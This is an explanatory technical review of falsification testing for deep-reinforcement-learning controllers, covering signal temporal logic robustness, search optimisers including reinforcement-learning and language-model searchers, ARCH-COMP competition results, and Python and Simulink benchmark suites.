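# Falsification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers: Search Methods, Local Optima and Benchmarks

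## What does falsification test in a learned controller?

Falsification tests control systems in simulation. The tester writes a safety requirement in a formal language, and a search program simulates runs with different starting conditions and inputs until one breaks the requirement or time runs out. Engineers developed the method for hand-designed controllers. Researchers now also apply it to neural-network controllers trained by deep reinforcement learning (DRL), a form of trial-and-error machine learning. Such a network learns how to brake a car or meter fuel during training, so engineers have no written rule to check.

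### The closed loop

The plant is the physical system under control, such as a car, an engine or a tank of water. Falsification replaces it with a simulator. Sensors measure the plant's state, the controller computes an action from that measurement, and actuators apply the action. This changes the plant's state, which the sensors measure again, forming a closed loop. The loop usually also receives an external input, such as a driver's foot on the pedal or the movement of another vehicle. Researchers call this combination of software and machinery a cyber-physical system.

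In adaptive cruise control, for example, the car under control, called the "ego" car, follows a lead car. It should travel at the speed its driver has set, as long as the gap to the lead car exceeds a safe distance. *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI* (Song, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tests a version in which the action is the ego car's acceleration and the external input is the lead car's acceleration.

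Falsification tests the whole loop of controller and environment. A network may output a slightly weak braking command in some state. Whether that matters depends on where the car ends up, what the network outputs there, and what the lead car does in the meantime. Checking the network's outputs one state at a time would miss failures that build up over several seconds.

Conventional controllers follow a design that an engineer can read. A PID controller (proportional, integral, derivative) works from the present error, its accumulation and its trend. Model predictive control uses a model of the plant to predict the next few moments and picks the action that optimises them. A DRL controller has no such design. During training the network acts in the simulator, receives a number called the reward after each step, and an algorithm adjusts its weights so that the total reward grows. Formally,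 training looks for the policy π, the mapping from states to actions, that maximises expected discounted reward:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t \,\middle|\, \pi\right]$$

Here r_t is the reward at step t, and γ is a discount factor that gives later rewards less weight. *RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts an established method of hazard analysis to reinforcement learning, concludes that the reward function implicitly defines all of the controller's objectives, including safety. Falsification begins once the developer has installed the trained network as the controller.

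### Why a high average reward is not enough

The expectation in that formula is an average over runs, but a safety requirement applies to every run. A controller that earns 100 points from 999 of 1,000 starting conditions, but crashes and earns nothing from the other one, averages 99.9 points. A tester who draws 100 starting conditions at random will miss the crash about nine times in ten.

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) made this case for learned agents in general, because standard evaluation is very inefficient at detecting rare catastrophic failures and can create a false sense of safety. A more recent paper, *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026), shows how large the gap between average and worst-case performance can be. In its cart-pole task, where a cart must move to keep a hinged pole upright, all the DRL controllers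 reached comparable total rewards in training but then failed formal verification. Their lowest reward varied severely across the evaluated scenarios, and in some they failed the task completely. The learning curves alone did not reveal these problems. The paper used the comparison to promote a rival training method, which passed verification, so its choice of baselines deserves some caution.

A second difficulty is that the reward may not contain the requirement at all. MathWorks' *Train DDPG Agent for Adaptive Cruise Control*, a tutorial from the company behind the Simulink simulation software, trains a cruise controller with this reward:

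$$r_t = -(0.1\,e_t^2 + a_{t-1}^2) + b_t$$

The term e is the difference between a reference speed and the ego car's speed, a is the previous acceleration command, and b is a bonus of 1 when the speed error is at most half a metre per second. The gap between the cars affects the reward only through the reference speed, which switches to the lead car's speed (or the driver's set speed, if lower) once the gap is shorter than the safe distance. An ego car that matches a steadily moving lead car therefore earns the maximum of 1 point per step, however far inside the safe distance it is. In the tutorial's demonstration run, the gap falls below the safe distance after about 30 of the 60 seconds. MathWorks presents this as the controller working as intended, since the car then slows down, but the run violates the requirement "always keep the safe distance".

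Penalising safety violations during training is only a partial remedy. Part of the reason, according to the book *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is that a violation may be rare but catastrophic and may not translate into a smooth numerical penalty. Song and colleagues penalised breaches of the safe distance when they trained their cruise controllers. Their stated rule was to run falsification only on systems that had kept the hard safety requirement through 100 random simulations. One of the search methods still found failures in a controller trained with TD3, a common DRL algorithm, in 25 of 30 repeated searches.

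### From a requirement to a number

A pass-or-fail verdict scores a near miss the same as a comfortably safe run, so it gives the search no direction. Signal temporal logic (STL), the usual specification language in this field, provides both a verdict and a measure of distance from failure. It describes signals, which are quantities that vary over time, such as speed or gap.

An STL formula joins comparisons with logical and temporal operators. Each operator has a rule for computing a number, called the robustness, from a simulated run. Robustness here does not mean a controller's resistance to disturbances. *Efficient Robust Monitoring for STL* (Donzé, Ferrère and Maler, 2013), which credits the idea for STL to Fainekos and Pappas, defines it by the rules below.

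| Formula | Read as | Robustness at time t |
|---|---|---|
| h(x) ≥ 0 | a comparison | the value of h(x) at t |
| ¬φ | not φ | minus the robustness of φ |
| φ ∧ ψ | φ and ψ | the smaller of the two values |
| φ ∨ ψ | φ or ψ | the larger of the two values |
| G[a,b] φ | always φ | the smallest value of φ between t+a and t+b |
| F[a,b] φ | eventually φ | the largest value of φ between t+a and t+b |

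Some papers write □ for "always" and ◇ for "eventually". The full language also has an "until" operator, from which both can be defined. "Always φ" means the same as "not eventually not φ", and the rules are consistent with this, because negating the values, taking the maximum and negating the result gives the minimum.

For cruise control, Song and colleagues write the hard safety requirement as G[0,50] (gap ≥ safe distance), which means that the gap must never drop below the safe distance during a 50-second run. The MathWorks tutorial sets the safe distance at 10 metres plus 1.4 seconds times the ego car's speed, so it is 38 metres at 20 metres per second and 52 metres at 30. The comparison's margin is the gap minus the safe distance.

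The table below applies this to two invented runs, shortened to 15 seconds and sampled at four instants. Both start with the ego car at 20 metres per second and the lead car at 25. In run A the lead car holds its speed, and in run B it slows to 20 metres per second between the fifth and the tenth second.

| Run | Time (s) | Ego speed (m/s) | Gap (m) | Safe distance (m) | Margin (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
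| A | 0 | 20 | 60 | 38 | +22 |
| A | 5 | 30 | 60 | 52 | +8 |
| A | 10 | 25 | 47.5 | 45 | +2.5 |
| A | 15 | 24 | 50 | 43.6 | +6.4 |
| B | 0 | 20 | 60 | 38 | +22 |
| B | 5 | 30 | 60 | 52 | +8 |
| B | 10 | 24 | 37.5 | 43.6 | −6.1 |
| B | 15 | 18 | 32.5 | 35.2 | −2.7 |

"Always" takes the smallest margin in each run, so run A has robustness +2.5 and satisfies the requirement, while run B has robustness −6.1 and violates it. The lead car's gentle braking in run B is therefore a counterexample, an input that makes the system break its specification. The cars do not crash if their speeds change evenly between samples, because they never come closer than about 31 metres. How serious a counterexample is depends on the requirement the tester wrote.

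Four samples are too few for a real test. Under the same assumption that speed changes evenly, run A's margin dips to about 1.5 metres at 8.6 seconds, between two samples. Coarse sampling can therefore miss a violation, but it cannot produce a false one if the measurements are accurate.

A car that never moved could still keep its distance, so Song and colleagues add a liveness requirement that the ego car reach at least 1 metre per second at some point. In run A, the margins for this requirement are 19, 29, 24 and 23. "Eventually" takes the largest, so the robustness is 29. Joining the two requirements with "and" gives 2.5, the smaller of their robustness values.

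When a controller must meet several conditions at once, the combined robustness is the smallest of their margins, regardless of units. *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a self-driving system that must keep its heading within 90 degrees and stay within 2.0 metres of the centre line. With a heading of 5 degrees and an offset of 0.5 metres, the margins are 85 degrees and 1.5 metres. The combined robustness is 1.5, and it would stay at 1.5 if the heading worsened to 80 degrees.

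Donzé and colleagues proved two properties that make robustness usable as a test. First, a run satisfies the formula if its robustness is positive and violates it if negative, and only a value of exactly zero is inconclusive. Second, if a run satisfies a formula with robustness 2.5, every other run whose signals differ from it by less than 2.5 at every moment also satisfies the formula. For the cruise controller, the relevant signal is the margin itself, in metres.

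### The search problem

With a number attached to every run, looking for a failure becomes a problem of minimisation. Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, give the standard form, here with i for the external input:

$$\min_{x_0,\; i}\; \rho\big(\varphi,\; M(x_0, i),\; 0\big)$$

M is the simulator of the whole closed loop, x_0 the initial state, φ the specification and ρ its robustness, evaluated from time 0. For cruise control, x_0 holds the starting positions and speeds of the cars, and i is the lead car's acceleration over the run. The search can stop as soon as it finds an x_0 and i that give a robustness below zero, because they are a counterexample even if that value is not the minimum.

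An input signal can take a different value at every moment, so testers usually describe it with a few numbers. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues illustrate this on a simulated car with an automatic transmission, a benchmark without a learned controller. The car's speed must not exceed 120 in the first 20 seconds. Seven throttle values and three brake values, spaced evenly over 50 seconds and joined by interpolation, define each input, so the search is over ten numbers. Full throttle at the first three points and none afterwards gives a robustness of +0.42. The car passes 120 in that run, but only after the 20 seconds that the formula covers. Full throttle throughout gives a robustness of −0.21, which makes it a counterexample.

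The tester has to supply a simulator, a specification, the allowed range of initial states and inputs, and a budget. An optimisation algorithm then proposes each new input based on the robustness values so far.

The simulator limits what any result can show. *NNV* (2020), a verification tool for neural networks, gives an example, again with a cruise controller and the 10-metre and 1.4-second rule. Its developers trained the network on a linear model of the car, and it worked quite well on that model but much less safely on a nonlinear one.

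The range a falsifier is allowed to search needs as much thought as the specification. The MathWorks tutorial starts the ego car at position 10 metres and 20 metres per second, and draws the lead car's position at random from the whole numbers 41 to 100. In 7 of those 60 cases, the initial gap is already below the required 38 metres. A falsifier searching this range could report a genuine violation at time zero, before the controller has acted, but it would not help evaluate the network. A range that lets the lead car brake harder than any real car can would be just as unhelpful.

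The budget is a number of simulations or a length of time. Song and colleagues allowed 300 simulations per search.

A falsification search returns one failing input, if it finds any. It doesn't measure how likely that input is on a real road. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) covers likelihood under two related tasks, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability that any failure occurs. Both require a probability model of the inputs, which plain falsification doesn't need.

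Falsification usually treats the system as a black box, which means the search program sets the inputs and reads the resulting signals but uses no other information. Corso and colleagues define a black box as a system whose model is unknown or too complex to reason about explicitly. A DRL controller usually fits the second description, because the developer has all the network's weights but the weights of a large network are hard to analyze. The black-box approach allows the same falsifier to run unchanged on a PID controller and on a neural network. However, a counterexample shows only that the loop failed, not whether the cause was the network, the limits of the car's brakes, or a requirement that no controller could meet.

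Formal verification tries to prove that no allowed input leads to a violation by reasoning about all possible runs of a mathematical model of the system. *OVERT* (2021), for instance, checks the same safe-distance rule for a neural-network cruise controller behind a braking lead car by enclosing the nonlinear parts of the dynamics between piecewise-linear bounds. A successful proof covers runs that nobody has simulated. However, verification is hard to scale, and Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues note that for many practical systems the problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can settle every case. Falsification is practical on far larger systems because it examines one run at a time. A counterexample proves that a failure occurs in the simulator, and anyone can replay it, but a search that finds none proves nothing by itself because it covers only some of the possible runs. *Formal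 Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes falsification as effective at identifying bugs but unable to guarantee correctness when it finds none.

### Three kinds of work with similar titles

When a DRL controller is falsified, the learned network is inside the loop being tested, and any search method can be used to look for violations. This is easily confused with using DRL as the search method, because papers on the two problems have similar titles. In *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Akazaki, Liu and colleagues (2018) train an agent to choose inputs, aiming to find a violation in fewer simulation runs than earlier optimisation methods needed. The system they test need not contain a neural network. The two can also be combined, with one trained network used to search for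 failures in another.

A neural network can also serve as a surrogate, a model that stands in for the system during the search and takes less computation to run. Kundu, Gon and Ray (2025), in *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, train a neural network or a decision tree to imitate the whole system. When the surrogate is a neural network, they apply tools built for finding errors in neural networks to it, although it does not control the system.

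## How does a falsifier choose the next input?

After each simulation, a falsifier has one more input paired with a robustness value. Search methods differ in how they use these pairs to choose the next input. Most are general-purpose optimisers that work on short lists of numbers, so how the tester turns an input signal into such a list affects the whole search.

### From a signal to ten numbers

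The search sets a signal's value at moments called control points. Between them, the signal holds its last value or follows a straight line or smooth curve to the next point, depending on the interpolation rule.

In the automatic transmission example, with its speed limit of 120 for the first 20 seconds, Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues let the throttle range from 0 to 100 and the brake from 0 to 325. Each candidate input is thus one point in a ten-dimensional box:

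$$(\theta_1,\dots,\theta_7,\; b_1, b_2, b_3) \in [0,100]^7 \times [0,325]^3$$

The throttle points fall at 0, 8.3, 16.7, 25, 33.3, 41.7 and 50 seconds, and the brake points at 0, 25 and 50. The near miss and the counterexample from the previous section look like this:

| Input | Throttle values | Brake values | Top speed in first 20 s | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near miss | 100, 100, 100, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 119.6 | +0.42 |
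| Counterexample | 100, 100, 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 0, 0, 0 | 120.2 | −0.21 |

The two inputs first differ at the fourth throttle point, five seconds after the period that the specification covers. Their robustness still differs because the throttle is interpolated between points. In the near miss, the smooth curve from 100 at 16.7 seconds to 0 at 25 seconds has already lowered the throttle to about 65 by 20 seconds. The last two throttle values affect the pedal only after 25 seconds, so they cannot change the robustness. A black-box optimiser cannot detect this in advance and will waste simulations varying those two values.

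Even full throttle breaks the limit by only 0.21, so very little of the box violates it. Uniform random sampling found no counterexample in ten runs of 1,500 simulations each. Part-X, a method that repeatedly divides up the search space, gave an upper bound of 0.07% on the failing share, at 95% confidence. This result appears in *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026), the report on a yearly competition where developers run their falsifiers on shared benchmarks.

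The choice of control points can decide whether a search succeeds. In the competition's free format, participants choose their own control points. In its fixed format, the transmission's inputs are piecewise constant and may change at most once every five seconds. *ARCH-COMP 2020 Category Report* (Ernst, Arcaini and colleagues, 2020) lists results for the tool Breach in both formats, with the same optimiser. With three throttle and two brake points at adjustable times in the free format, Breach found inputs that broke the speed limit in all 50 runs, after 11 simulations on average, but it failed in all 50 runs in the fixed format.

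A likely reason is that Breach starts by testing extreme values. Five values, each at its minimum or maximum, allow 32 combinations. Ten throttle and ten brake values allow more than a million, and Breach tries at most 64.

Using fewer points also has a drawback, because it can remove failing inputs from the search space. If a failure requires a quick tap of the brake between two control points, no optimiser can find it. The competition rules require free-format choices to be based on the problem's specification, not on prior knowledge of the solutions (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025, *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report*).

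### Simulated annealing

Simulated annealing takes its name from the slow cooling of metal. Shi and colleagues give a version for falsification that works as follows.

1. Draw a random input from the allowed ranges, simulate it and compute its robustness. Stop if the robustness is negative.
2. Change the current input slightly and simulate the result. Stop if the robustness is negative.
3. Compute Δ, the new robustness minus the current one. If Δ is negative, the new input becomes the current one.
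4. If Δ is zero or positive, the new input still becomes the current one with probability

$$P = e^{-\Delta/T}$$

5. Lower the temperature T and return to step 2. After a set number of rounds, start again from a new random input, until the budget runs out.

Suppose the current input has robustness 5 and the new one has robustness 7, so Δ is 2. At a temperature of 10, the search accepts this worse input with probability e^(−0.2), or about 0.82. At a temperature of 1 the probability is 0.14, and at 0.1 it is practically zero. As the temperature falls, the search goes from accepting many worse inputs to accepting almost only improvements. Accepting some worse inputs lets it leave a shallow local minimum, where every small change to the input raises the robustness.

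The temperature has the same units as the robustness, so a setting that suits one specification can be wrong for another. For a limit on engine speed, an increase in robustness of 50 revolutions per minute is trivial, but at a temperature of 10 the search would accept it less than 1% of the time.

Simulated annealing also makes little use of its earlier simulations, which may have taken hours. Its next step depends only on the current input, the temperature and chance.

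### Other optimisers, and the tools that run them

Nelder-Mead keeps a set of inputs, one more than the number of dimensions, so eleven for the transmission. It reflects the worst input through the centre of the others. If that lowers the robustness enough, it tries a longer step in the same direction. If not, it tries a shorter one, and if that also fails, it pulls the whole set towards the best input. This is a local method, and its result depends heavily on where it starts.

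Breach, a MATLAB toolbox, samples the search space before it starts optimising. In the configuration that Ernst and colleagues describe, it tests up to 64 extreme inputs, then tests inputs spread evenly over the search space until it has run 100 simulations in total. It then runs Nelder-Mead from the most promising results. If Breach consistently finds a falsifying input in fewer than 100 simulations, Nelder-Mead never ran, and Ernst and colleagues conclude that the problem is probably trivial.

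The covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES) draws a batch of inputs from a bell-shaped distribution and ranks them by robustness. It then moves the centre of the distribution towards the best inputs and stretches the distribution in their direction. If the speed rises only when several throttle values rise together, the distribution should stretch in the direction where those values increase together. ForeSee, a falsifier that extends Breach, offers only CMA-ES because its developers found that CMA-ES outperformed the other optimisers.

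The cross-entropy method follows a similar but simpler loop. It draws a batch of inputs, keeps the fraction with the lowest robustness, fits a new distribution to those and draws again from it.

Bayesian optimisation uses every result so far. It fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, which gives a predicted robustness and an uncertainty for each untried input. A second formula, the acquisition function, turns these into a score. A common one is expected improvement, where ρ_best is the lowest robustness found so far:

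$$EI(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\; \rho_{\text{best}} - \rho(x))\big]$$

The score is high where the model predicts low robustness or is very uncertain. The search simulates the input with the highest score, refits the model and repeats. Each step takes more computation than a step of simulated annealing, but the extra computation is worthwhile when each simulation is slow.

Stochastic optimisation with adaptive restart (SOAR) uses a Gaussian process over the whole search space to pick a starting point, then searches locally from there. When the local search stops making enough progress, SOAR ends it and uses the updated Gaussian process to choose the next start. Simulated annealing instead restarts at random after a fixed number of rounds. In Ernst and colleagues' report, the MATLAB toolbox S-TaLiRo, using SOAR, found inputs that broke the transmission's speed limit in all 50 free-format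 runs. It needed 119 simulations on average, about ten times as many as Breach, whose extreme inputs happened to suit this problem.

PSY-TaLiRo is the Python version of S-TaLiRo. It is modular, so a user can change the optimiser and keep the rest. Shi and colleagues used it as their baseline for testing DRL controllers. These toolboxes can each run several search methods, so a result for "S-TaLiRo" means little without the name of the optimiser.

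| Tool | Platform | Search methods |
|---|---|---|
| Breach | MATLAB | Extreme inputs, evenly spread samples and Nelder-Mead; CMA-ES through ForeSee |
| S-TaLiRo | MATLAB | Simulated annealing, cross-entropy, SOAR |
| PSY-TaLiRo | Python | Random sampling, dual annealing (a variant of simulated annealing), Bayesian optimisation, Part-X |

### Reinforcement learning as the searcher

The optimisers described so far fix the whole input signal before the simulation starts. A reinforcement learning agent can instead choose the input piece by piece and react to what the system does. In the method of Akazaki and colleagues, the agent observes the system's outputs and picks an input value, then the simulator advances one time step. A monitor computes the robustness at that moment and converts it into a reward. If the full run contains no violation, the agent keeps what it has learned and starts a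 new run.

The reward follows from the definition of "always". The robustness of an "always" specification is the smallest of the step values ρ_j, and a standard smooth approximation of a minimum is

$$\min_j \rho_j \approx -\log \sum_j e^{-\rho_j}$$

Making the left side small therefore means making the sum on the right large. A reinforcement learning agent already maximises a sum of rewards, so each step can contribute one term, shifted by a constant:

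$$r_j = e^{-\rho_j} - 1$$

The reward is positive exactly when the system is in violation. A margin of 1 gives −0.63 and a violation of 1 gives +1.72. The reward is nearly flat far from a violation, so margins of 20 and 40 both give almost exactly −1. In an extended version of the paper, Akazaki and colleagues varied the scaling of the exponent between 0.125 and 4 on one benchmark and found no significant effect.

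The extended version compares two learning algorithms, A3C and DDQN, with random sampling, cross-entropy and simulated annealing. Each search could use up to 200 simulations. The test systems were the automatic transmission, a line of five cars in which the last four follow automatically, and an engine fuel controller from Toyota. None had a learned controller. The table gives the falsification rate for some specifications, based on 100 searches per entry for the first two systems and 20 for the fuel controller.

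| Specification | A3C | DDQN | Random | Cross-entropy | Simulated annealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars: gap between last two stays at or below 40 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 30% |
| Cars: a more complex rule on the same gap | 24% | 36% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Transmission: speed stays at or below 160 for 100 s | 41% | 96% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Transmission: no quick return to second gear | 70% | 47% | 100% | 75% | 26% |
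| Fuel control: error settles after a pedal jump | 45% | 0% | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| Fuel control: error settles after a sensor failure | 20% | 0% | 85% | 95% | 60% |

When reinforcement learning worked, it was sometimes very fast. On the first specification in the table, both reinforcement learning algorithms needed a median of 3 simulations, compared with 29 for cross-entropy and 128.5 for simulated annealing.

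This advantage depended on what the agent could observe. When Akazaki and colleagues hid the cars' positions and showed the agent only the robustness, both algorithms performed exactly like random sampling. The researchers suspect a similar cause for the results on fuel control, where the model exposes only the control error and the operating mode. The error also usually dies out well within the five seconds between the agent's decisions, so the agent has little to learn from.

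A newer tool, CRLFal, tries to give the agent better feedback by rewarding it at each step according to how much the latest behaviour contributes causally to a violation, as Khandait and colleagues describe in the 2026 report. With a budget of 100 simulations, it falsified all ten transmission specifications in ten out of ten runs. It needed an average of 31 simulations to break the speed limit of 120. Akazaki and colleagues' method, entered in the 2020 competition as falsify, had broken that limit in 39 of 50 fixed-format runs, with an average of 126 simulations in the successful ones. The 2026 report has no CRLFal result for its magnet-levitation benchmark, which has a neural-network controller.

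Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden, in *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies*, used reinforcement learning to search for failures in learned controllers. They tested two neural networks that follow a lead car on a motorway and aim to stay two seconds behind it. One had learned by imitating example driving, the other by reinforcement learning. The searching agent drove the lead car and set its acceleration every 40 milliseconds, based on the follower's speed and acceleration, the speed difference and the time gap between the cars.

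Its reward was the inverse of the time gap in seconds, capped at 100. The reward grows as the follower gets closer, so it serves the same purpose as STL robustness. To keep the driving plausible, Kuutti and colleagues limited the lead car's acceleration to between −6 and 2 metres per second squared and tried four ranges of speed.

In 50,000 episodes of up to five minutes with each policy, the agent caused 11,227 collisions with the imitation-trained policy and 16 with the reinforcement-trained one. All 16 occurred when the lead car could reach 35 metres per second, above the maximum of 30 that the policy had met in training. The collisions exposed a fault in the imitation-trained policy, which kept accelerating to close any gap of more than two seconds, even if the lead car was already braking hard.

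Earlier tests with hand-written manoeuvres ran for ten simulated hours per policy and produced no collisions. The imitation-trained policy even looked safer in these tests, with a smallest time gap of 1.7 seconds against 1.1 for the other. Kuutti and colleagues take this as evidence that their method beats manual testing, but the comparison is uneven because their agent ran for longer. Depending on the speed range, it needed an average of 245 to 1,031 episodes, or 20 to 86 simulated hours, to cause its first collision with the weaker policy. A ten-hour limit would usually have stopped it before that collision.

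A single training run also tended to settle on one way of causing a crash, while other runs found different ones. Finding the range of a controller's faults therefore requires training the searcher several times.

### A language model as the searcher

In September 2026, Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues presented LLM-Falsifier, which runs on PSY-TaLiRo and uses a large language model in place of the optimiser. The ARCH-COMP report published that July already included a falsifier of this kind, GLLMPro, although Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues describe theirs as the first they know of.

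LLM-Falsifier needs no initial samples. It asks the model for one input at a time, simulates it and adds the result to the next prompt. For the transmission, the full prompt contains:

- the STL formula and an instruction to find an input that violates it
- the name of the relevant output, "speed"
- the range and meaning of each of the ten numbers, such as the throttle level at 0 seconds
- the last ten inputs, in the order tried, with their robustness
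- the output's value at the control points for each of those inputs
- the critical time, which is the moment that determines the robustness, and the output's value then

For the near miss, the critical time is 20 seconds and the speed is 119.6. A numerical optimiser would receive only the ten inputs and the robustness, 0.42.

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues tested which parts of the prompt matter by building it up in four stages. They ran each stage ten times per specification with a small model, gpt-5-nano. Each entry below gives the number of successful runs, followed by the average number of simulations in those runs.

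| Specification | Numbers only | Plus formula and names | Plus output values | Plus critical time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission: speed limit of 120 | 9; 25.2 | 10; 1.4 | 10; 1.4 | 10; 1.2 |
| Transmission: at low engine speed, stay below 50 for 8 s | 5; 60.2 | 9; 50.7 | 10; 14.2 | 10; 9.3 |
| Cars: gap between last two stays at or below 40 | 10; 11.4 | 10; 1.0 | 10; 1.1 | 10; 1.0 |
| Cars: a conditional rule on two gaps | 10; 12.0 | 5; 59.0 | 4; 49.5 | 7; 29.0 |
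| Magnet: narrow range of target positions | 10; 1.0 | 10; 1.0 | 10; 1.0 | 10; 1.0 |

For the simple limits, nearly all of the gain comes from the formula and names. The low-engine-speed rule is harder because the car has to go fast early without revving the engine. The output values and critical time helped more there. On the conditional rule for the cars, the added information made the search worse.

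The main comparison used a stronger model, gpt-5-mini with high reasoning effort, on 21 specifications from the 2025 competition. It ranked tools by falsification rate and broke ties by the average number of simulations. LLM-Falsifier came first on 14 specifications, including two ties, although it had a budget of 100 simulations and the other tools had 1,500. Some margins were large, such as 1 simulation against the best competitor's average of 192 on a magnet specification, and 9 against 111 on a car specification. On four specifications, LLM-Falsifier found no falsifying input in any run. Two of those concern gear changes, where the robustness stays at fixed levels, so the search has no slope to follow.

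On six specifications, it found a counterexample with its first simulation in every run. A purely numerical optimiser has no information before its first sample, but it can still find a counterexample on its first simulation if it always tests extreme values. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues therefore go too far when they call this essentially impossible for such an optimiser. In the 2020 competition, Breach falsified one of the six, a rule for the cars, on its first simulation in all 50 runs, and it took two or three simulations on two of the others.

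The language model seems to gain something from reasoning about the system. When asked about the speed limit, the open model gpt-oss-20b wrote that it needed high throttle and low brake, then set them to 100 and 0. The developers of the falsifier ATheNA gave it a similar hint, a hand-written score that rewards high throttle and low braking. Its simulated annealing search still failed in all ten runs of up to 1,500 simulations, because small random changes rarely bring all the relevant values to their extremes at once.

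Meaningful signal names probably matter, but the ablation cannot show how much, because the second stage added the names and the formula together and no stage paired the formula with meaningless names. The magnet result in the table cannot depend on names, since the model succeeded immediately with numbers alone. Memorization could also explain the transmission result, since that benchmark has been public for about a decade and the model's training data may include descriptions of it.

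A search that needs fewer simulations can still take longer. On the transmission, each round took 82 seconds on average with gpt-5-mini and 4 seconds with gpt-oss-20b. If the simulator runs in a second or two, a conventional optimiser could try dozens of inputs in the time gpt-5-mini takes to propose one.

Four of the 21 specifications involve a neural-network controller, three for the levitating magnet and one for a steam condenser. LLM-Falsifier succeeded in every run on the magnet specification in the table. On a second magnet specification, it succeeded in only 1 of 10 runs, while random sampling succeeded in all 10, after 39 simulations on average. LLM-Falsifier never succeeded on the other two. Its small simulation budget may partly explain these failures. GLLMPro, which had 1,500 simulations and the simpler fixed-format inputs, falsified the second magnet specification in all 10 runs,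 after 158 simulations on average.

LLM-Falsifier has no known results on a DRL controller, since neither controller it was tested on is described as one. The magnet controller comes from a MathWorks example in which a network learns to predict the plant's behaviour and the controller inverts that prediction to choose an action.

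## Which control benchmarks are the methods tested on?

Much of the published evidence on falsifying DRL controllers comes from two collections of simulated tasks, one of small Python simulations and the other of larger Simulink models. The yearly ARCH-COMP competition has its own tasks, but few of them contain a neural network. Falsification rates depend heavily on which systems the researchers kept and where they set the safety limits.

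### Small tasks in Python

In *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, a study of formal verification, Zhu and colleagues (2019) trained neural-network controllers for 15 control tasks. Shi and colleagues later reused eight of the tasks and their trained networks to compare falsifiers. All eight networks were trained with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a DRL algorithm for continuous actions.

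The falsifier picks a starting state from an allowed range, and the network then controls the plant for 200 or 300 steps. The search therefore has one dimension for each state variable the network reads. The table lists the tasks as Shi and colleagues describe them.

| Task | Search dimensions | Controller outputs | Neurons per hidden layer | Requirement at every step | Sub-specifications |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
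| Cart-pole | 4 | 1 | 300, 250, 200 | Pole within 90° of upright, cart within 0.3 m of the origin, two velocities below 0.3 and 0.5 m/s | 8 |
| Pendulum | 2 | 1 | 280, 240, 200 | Within 90° of upright, angular velocity below π/2 rad/s | 4 |
| Quadcopter | 2 | 1 | 240, 200 | Pitch and yaw within 90° | 4 |
| Self-driving | 2 | 1 | 300, 250, 200 | Heading within 90° of the road's direction, at most 2.0 m from the centre line | 4 |
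| Lane keeping | 4 | 2 | 240, 200 | Distance below 0.9 m | 2 |
| 4-car platoon | 7 | 4 | 500, 400, 300 | Seven limits between 0.35 and 2.0 | 14 |
| 8-car platoon | 15 | 8 | 400, 300, 200 | Fifteen limits between 0.5 and 2.0 | 30 |
| Oscillator | 18 | 2 | 280, 240, 200 | Filter output below 0.05 | 1 |

A limit that applies in both directions counts as two sub-specifications. In the self-driving task, for example, the car can leave the road on the left or right. It moves at constant speed along a road with a canal on each side, and the network only steers. The oscillator benchmark has 18 state variables, two from the oscillator and 16 from the filter it feeds, but its one requirement concerns only the filter's output.

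The formulas are more reliable than the descriptions that go with them. Shi and colleagues describe the lane-keeping variable as the distance to the cars in front, but the formula requires it to stay below 0.9 metres, which would force the car to follow dangerously closely. The formula makes sense only if the variable is the car's distance from the middle of its lane. They also describe all seven platoon variables as distances between consecutive cars, but four cars have only three such distances.

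Shi and colleagues left out the other seven tasks because those controllers had never broken a requirement in Zhu and colleagues' experiments, which ran each controller 1,000 times. However, even with no failures in 1,000 random runs, up to about 0.3% of inputs could still cause a failure, at 95% confidence. At most about 0.07% of inputs break the automatic transmission's speed limit of 120, so it would pass the same check at least about half the time, yet several falsifiers find a violation in every search.

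The seven omitted controllers may therefore have failures that only a guided search would find. Success rates on the other eight measure how well a tool finds failures in controllers already known to fail in ordinary simulation, not how many DRL controllers have failures.

### Industrial models in Simulink

Song and colleagues wanted tasks closer to industrial practice, so they selected nine systems from research papers and the models that come with MATLAB's control toolboxes. Each system had to be open-source, reasonably complex, built in Simulink and documented well enough for them to design a reward. Each came with a conventional controller, and they trained one to four DRL controllers to replace it, 23 in total. They tried several algorithms, network settings and reward functions, and kept the variants that worked best.

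| Plant | Conventional controller | DRL algorithms | Hard safety requirement | Simulink blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | Model predictive | DDPG, TD3, SAC | Gap ≥ safe distance, 0–50 s | 297 |
| Lane keeping | Model predictive | DDPG, PPO, A2C, SAC | Error ≤ 0.85, 0–15 s | 427 |
| Valet parking | Model predictive | DDPG, TD3 | Error ≤ 1, 0–12 s | 224 |
| Chemical reactor | Model predictive | DDPG, PPO, TD3 | Error ≤ 0.5, 25–30 s | 316 |
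| Rocket landing | Model predictive | DDPG | Error ≤ 0.5, 14.8–15 s | 175 |
| Engine fuel control | PI and feedforward | DDPG, PPO, A2C | Deviation ≤ 0.2, 0–30 s | 281 |
| Wind turbine | PID and lookup table | DDPG, PPO | Blade angle ≤ 14.2, 30–630 s | 161 |
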